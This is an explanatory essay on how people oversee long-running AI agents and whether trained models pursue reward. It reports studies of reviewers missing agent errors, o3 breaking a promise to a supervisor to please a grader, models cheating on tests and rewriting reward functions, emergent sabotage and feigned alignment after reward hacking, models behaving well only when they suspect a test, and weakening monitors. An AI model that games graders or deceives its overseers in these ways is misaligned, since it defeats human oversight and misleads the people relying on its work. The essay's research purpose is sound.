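An agent that works for hours leaves people more to check than a chat reply does. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

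In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent that keeps a record of its steps, including screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the users noticed, and none of them reached the correct figure.

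In a second study, twelve people judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. They could see the evidence, but were less likely to look for mistakes in how the agent carried out a plan when the plan seemed sensible. In a third study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

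In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers planted defects in some of the agent's programs that the automatic checks did not catch, and they warned participants that passing those checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. After most of the failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

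Careful checking also took time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In the earlier inspection example, an owner who imposes no extra penalty needs to catch 26% of fakes. If the owner spotted fakes at the same rate as these participants spotted defects, that would require inspecting two months in three.

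That may be optimistic, because nobody had trained the coding agent to get past its reviewers. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters caught about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 52% of those it wrote afterwards.

Obvious failures made the participants more careful, but the effect may not have lasted. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a program that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they had reviewed one correct program in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs a larger test. If the result is confirmed, an agent that usually does good work will face its least careful checks after a run of successes.

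## Tests of whether trained models pursue reward itself

The models that learned to mislead their raters may not have wanted high ratings. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, whether or not the model knows that a reward exists. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume an agent that forms theories about where its reward comes from and acts to get more of it. Byrnes thinks programmers could deliberately make an agent want its button pressed. Good ratings can't show whether ordinary training produces such agents by accident, because an agent that cares about the work and one that cares about the rating behave alike as long as good work earns high ratings.

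### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in 2022 that trained agents would mostly not care about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* treats reward as something that changes an agent, but not necessarily something the agent wants. When a person presses a button because a robot has put trash in a bin, the robot's network has just been processing trash, bins and the movement of its own arm. The press strengthens those computations, but it can't strengthen thoughts about the button unless the robot was having them.

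Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, a robot is a reward optimizer if it would rather have the reward button pressed than the room tidied, but not if it keeps tidying after someone disconnects the button.

Turner argues that developers who keep the agents that score well do not necessarily end up with agents that want to score well. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, but few people have that as their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things to the same degree.

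According to textbook theorems, some learning methods end up with the policy that earns the most reward, even if it involves tampering, but this is guaranteed only if the method takes account of every option. A real robot that tried every action would soon wreck itself. It can also avoid learning to seek tampering by never trying it, much as people avoid cocaine addiction by never trying the drug. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because its formula maximises reward by definition, but thinks this has little bearing on trained networks.

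### What a language model already knows

The essay covers only methods that make an action more likely when reward follows it and do no planning. Critics reply that the interesting agents do plan. A program that searches through possible actions for the one with the highest predicted reward is literally aiming at reward. This objection applies to an agent to the extent that its behaviour comes from such a search rather than from trained habit.

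Turner has given up part of the argument in response to another reply. In his 2022 essay, he asked why an untrained agent would ever think "putting trash away will lead to reward", any more than "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward, graders and AI systems that pursue high scores. Some of its early reasoning may therefore be about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning like any other. Turner now thinks reward optimizers are more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a Claude model towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

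Once a model can reason about reward, doing so may also earn it more reward. If the bookkeeping firm's owner wrongly prefers tidy fake books to honest ones in five months out of 100, an agent that works out what the owner will approve wins approval in all 100 months, while an agent that aims at honest books wins it in only 95. Training therefore favours the first agent, just as labelling mistakes favoured the human simulator in the diamond example.

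### Seeking reward and hacking it

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes *reward hacking*, which is getting high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, from *reward-seeking*, which is reasoning about what will earn high reward and acting on that reasoning. A model can do either without the other, so reports of models cheating on tests don't show that those models are reward-seeking.

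| | Unintended behaviour | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons about reward** | Writes the expected test answers into a program after concluding that this will score higher | Considers doing so, decides that a grader would probably notice, and writes a proper program |
| **Doesn't reason about reward** | Circles the lagoon in the boat race | Writes a proper program |

The boat program had no concept of a grader. The model in the upper right cell is harder to deal with, because its work looks faultless and doesn't show what the model would do with a worse grader.

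Motives other than wanting reward could also produce this pattern. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if training can produce an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, it can also produce AIs with similar motives that are at least as plausible. These AIs would score just as well but carry different risks.

### Teaching two copies opposite things about the grader

To find out which kind of model they have, researchers need a case where the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants another. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built such cases by changing what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model has a representation of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes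 the grader rewards.

The simplest test is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may recognise this as a test. In one example, a model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore used training to instil beliefs about such preferences. A language model wrote thousands of documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where the belief was true. The model under study then trained on them, as it had once trained on ordinary text. The documents described only what the grader or the leadership preferred, not how AI models responded, because the model might have copied that behaviour.

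Most of the preferences were trivial, such as whether Python code should use single or double quotation marks. There is no right answer, so a model has little reason to choose either style except to please someone.

Early versions of the test failed because a model could follow a party's preference without aiming to please that party. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favored a certain style of code. The model adopted that style because it reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law. Similarly, a model that cares only about users might copy the grader's taste, assuming that users share it.

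The final method closes off that inference by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that the developer D prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs with the feature, the measure is

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

where logit x = ln(x / (1 − x)). A model that follows the grader has a positive Δ, and one that follows the developer has a negative Δ. The logarithm stops the measure from flattening out near 0% and 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% is only nine points, for instance, but it multiplies the odds by 11.

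Each set of beliefs about one party took about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three.

### A broken promise

The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as the run went on. When the contest was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the result changed little. So the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to anything they had read.

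In one coding test of honesty, a model can finish the job only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. One of two copies of the model learned that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
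| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula to the percentages. A model that put the leadership first would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version often stated its reasons, acknowledging the conflict and siding with the grader anyway.

Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour, while documents describing one that rewards honesty made it mostly honest. That honesty depended on the model's belief that honesty was rewarded, and the leadership's stated wish for honesty did not have the same effect. The earlier version became more honest after reading either set. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent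 in the model's reasoning generally.

They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b whose training had taught it to cheat on tests. Switching the grader's preference shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning to exploit particular tests seems to have made the model more attentive to graders generally.

These results don't show that the models want reward in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that uses it for some other end, such as avoiding changes to itself. After thousands of graded programming problems, a model might also treat whatever the grader checks as the best available description of the task. In the promise experiment, the model still finishes the job, whereas Turner's reward optimizer would choose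 the reward without finishing the job. One transcript comes closer to Turner's sense. In it, a user asked for an odd number, text attached to the request showed that a grader would reward even ones, and a late version of o3 explicitly disregarded the user. But the researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The o3 results come from versions without safety training, and mostly from code, where training is heaviest and the signs of a grader are easiest to spot. The documents could also favour one party in a way nobody noticed. The graders were also automated, whereas a model that had learned the same lesson from human graders would pay attention to the owner's opinion of the books.

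*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an independent attempt to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The attempt didn't find the growing preference for the grader. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in some way that matters, or the effect may be less general than it first looked. With one positive series and one failure to repeat it, it's too early to say that reinforcement learning usually has this effect.

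Evidence from models' internal activity doesn't depend on trained-in beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal representations that distinguished environments where cheating was easier from those where it was harder. Pushing the model's activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation was helping the model earn reward.

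### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If reward-seeking grows during training, developers would like to know why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*. This mathematical framework measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

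A standard equation from the study of natural selection gives the flavour of such an account. Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts show some trait, that these attempts earn r₁ on average and the others r₀, and that the average over all attempts is r̄. If a training step makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to its reward, the trait's share changes by

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) / r̄.

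If 1% of attempts include reasoning about the grader and earn 0.9, while the rest earn 0.6, one step raises the share to about 1.5%. The equation does not depend on why the attempts with the trait did better. A trait can spread because it earns reward, or merely because it tends to occur in attempts that do well for some other reason. It will hardly spread while p is close to zero, which was Turner's point about thoughts an agent never has.

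*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay built around a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. An invented example shows how this could happen. A model starts out 1,000 times as likely to rely on a habit suited to its current task as to reason about the grader, and both work equally well. Training lasts twelve rounds, and each round doubles the weight of whatever it rewards.

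If all twelve rounds use one kind of task, the habit and reasoning about the grader both double in likelihood twelve times, so the habit remains 1,000 times as likely. If each round uses a different kind of task, each habit doubles only once. Reasoning about the grader is useful in every round, so it doubles twelve times and ends up about twice as likely as any one habit.

In the essay's own model, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where reward-seeking became dominant and cases where it didn't was close to a straight line.

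Varied training, though, gives the same advantage to every strategy that works across all the tasks, including careful reasoning and doing what the user asks. Turner noted in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward but would select just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. Variety therefore helps explain why training might produce a general motive rather than a collection of narrow habits. Which general motive it produces depends on how common each one was to begin with and how often the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. Developers can influence both, for instance by fixing a faulty test before training on it.

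### When cheating spreads

Cheating that goes uncorrected in training may change more than a model's attitude to graders. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it where those methods worked, in real coding environments from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, feign agreement with its developers' aims and attempt sabotage in coding work. Safety training on ordinary chat questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

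One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. This fits Turner's view better than the view that models simply learn to want reward. The model could earn reward by the same methods under either instruction, so the difference must lie in what it took its cheating to mean and in which thoughts the reward then strengthened. The remedy has practical limits, since Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

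### Models that suspect a test

A person can rate only the work they look at. A model that behaves well whenever it expects a grade will therefore get the same ratings as one that always behaves well. Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, expects competent reward-seekers to behave well under oversight and badly once they predict that the graders are absent or flawed. He cites a 2026 incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so he attributes it to a general pursuit of reward, and he considers today's models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The o3 experiments support his view, but the null result on Olmo suggests that it is too broad.

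The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that models behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against misconduct carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

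Such awareness could make tests understate how often an agent cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that the bookkeeping agent never fakes the books when it suspects a check, and fakes them half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a check in 90% of tests, testers will see faked books in 5% of tests. If it suspects a check in 20% of ordinary months, the owner will get faked books in 40% of those months. Running more tests would make the 5% estimate more precise, but the testers still wouldn't learn about the 40%.

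A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, because it may decide that the question doesn't matter. It may also have the same suspicion during real work, in which case the tests would be fairly representative. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often the model suspects a test in each setting and check whether its behavior changes when it does.

Developers can also watch agents during real work, usually with a second model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let such a monitor catch misconduct are weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute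 had expected.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Users benefit from this whatever the cause. The models could be cheating less because they have come to care about the task, or because they have learned that graders now catch cheating. Giving copies of these models opposite beliefs about their graders could help separate the two explanations, provided the beliefs take hold and the models don't recognise the experiment.
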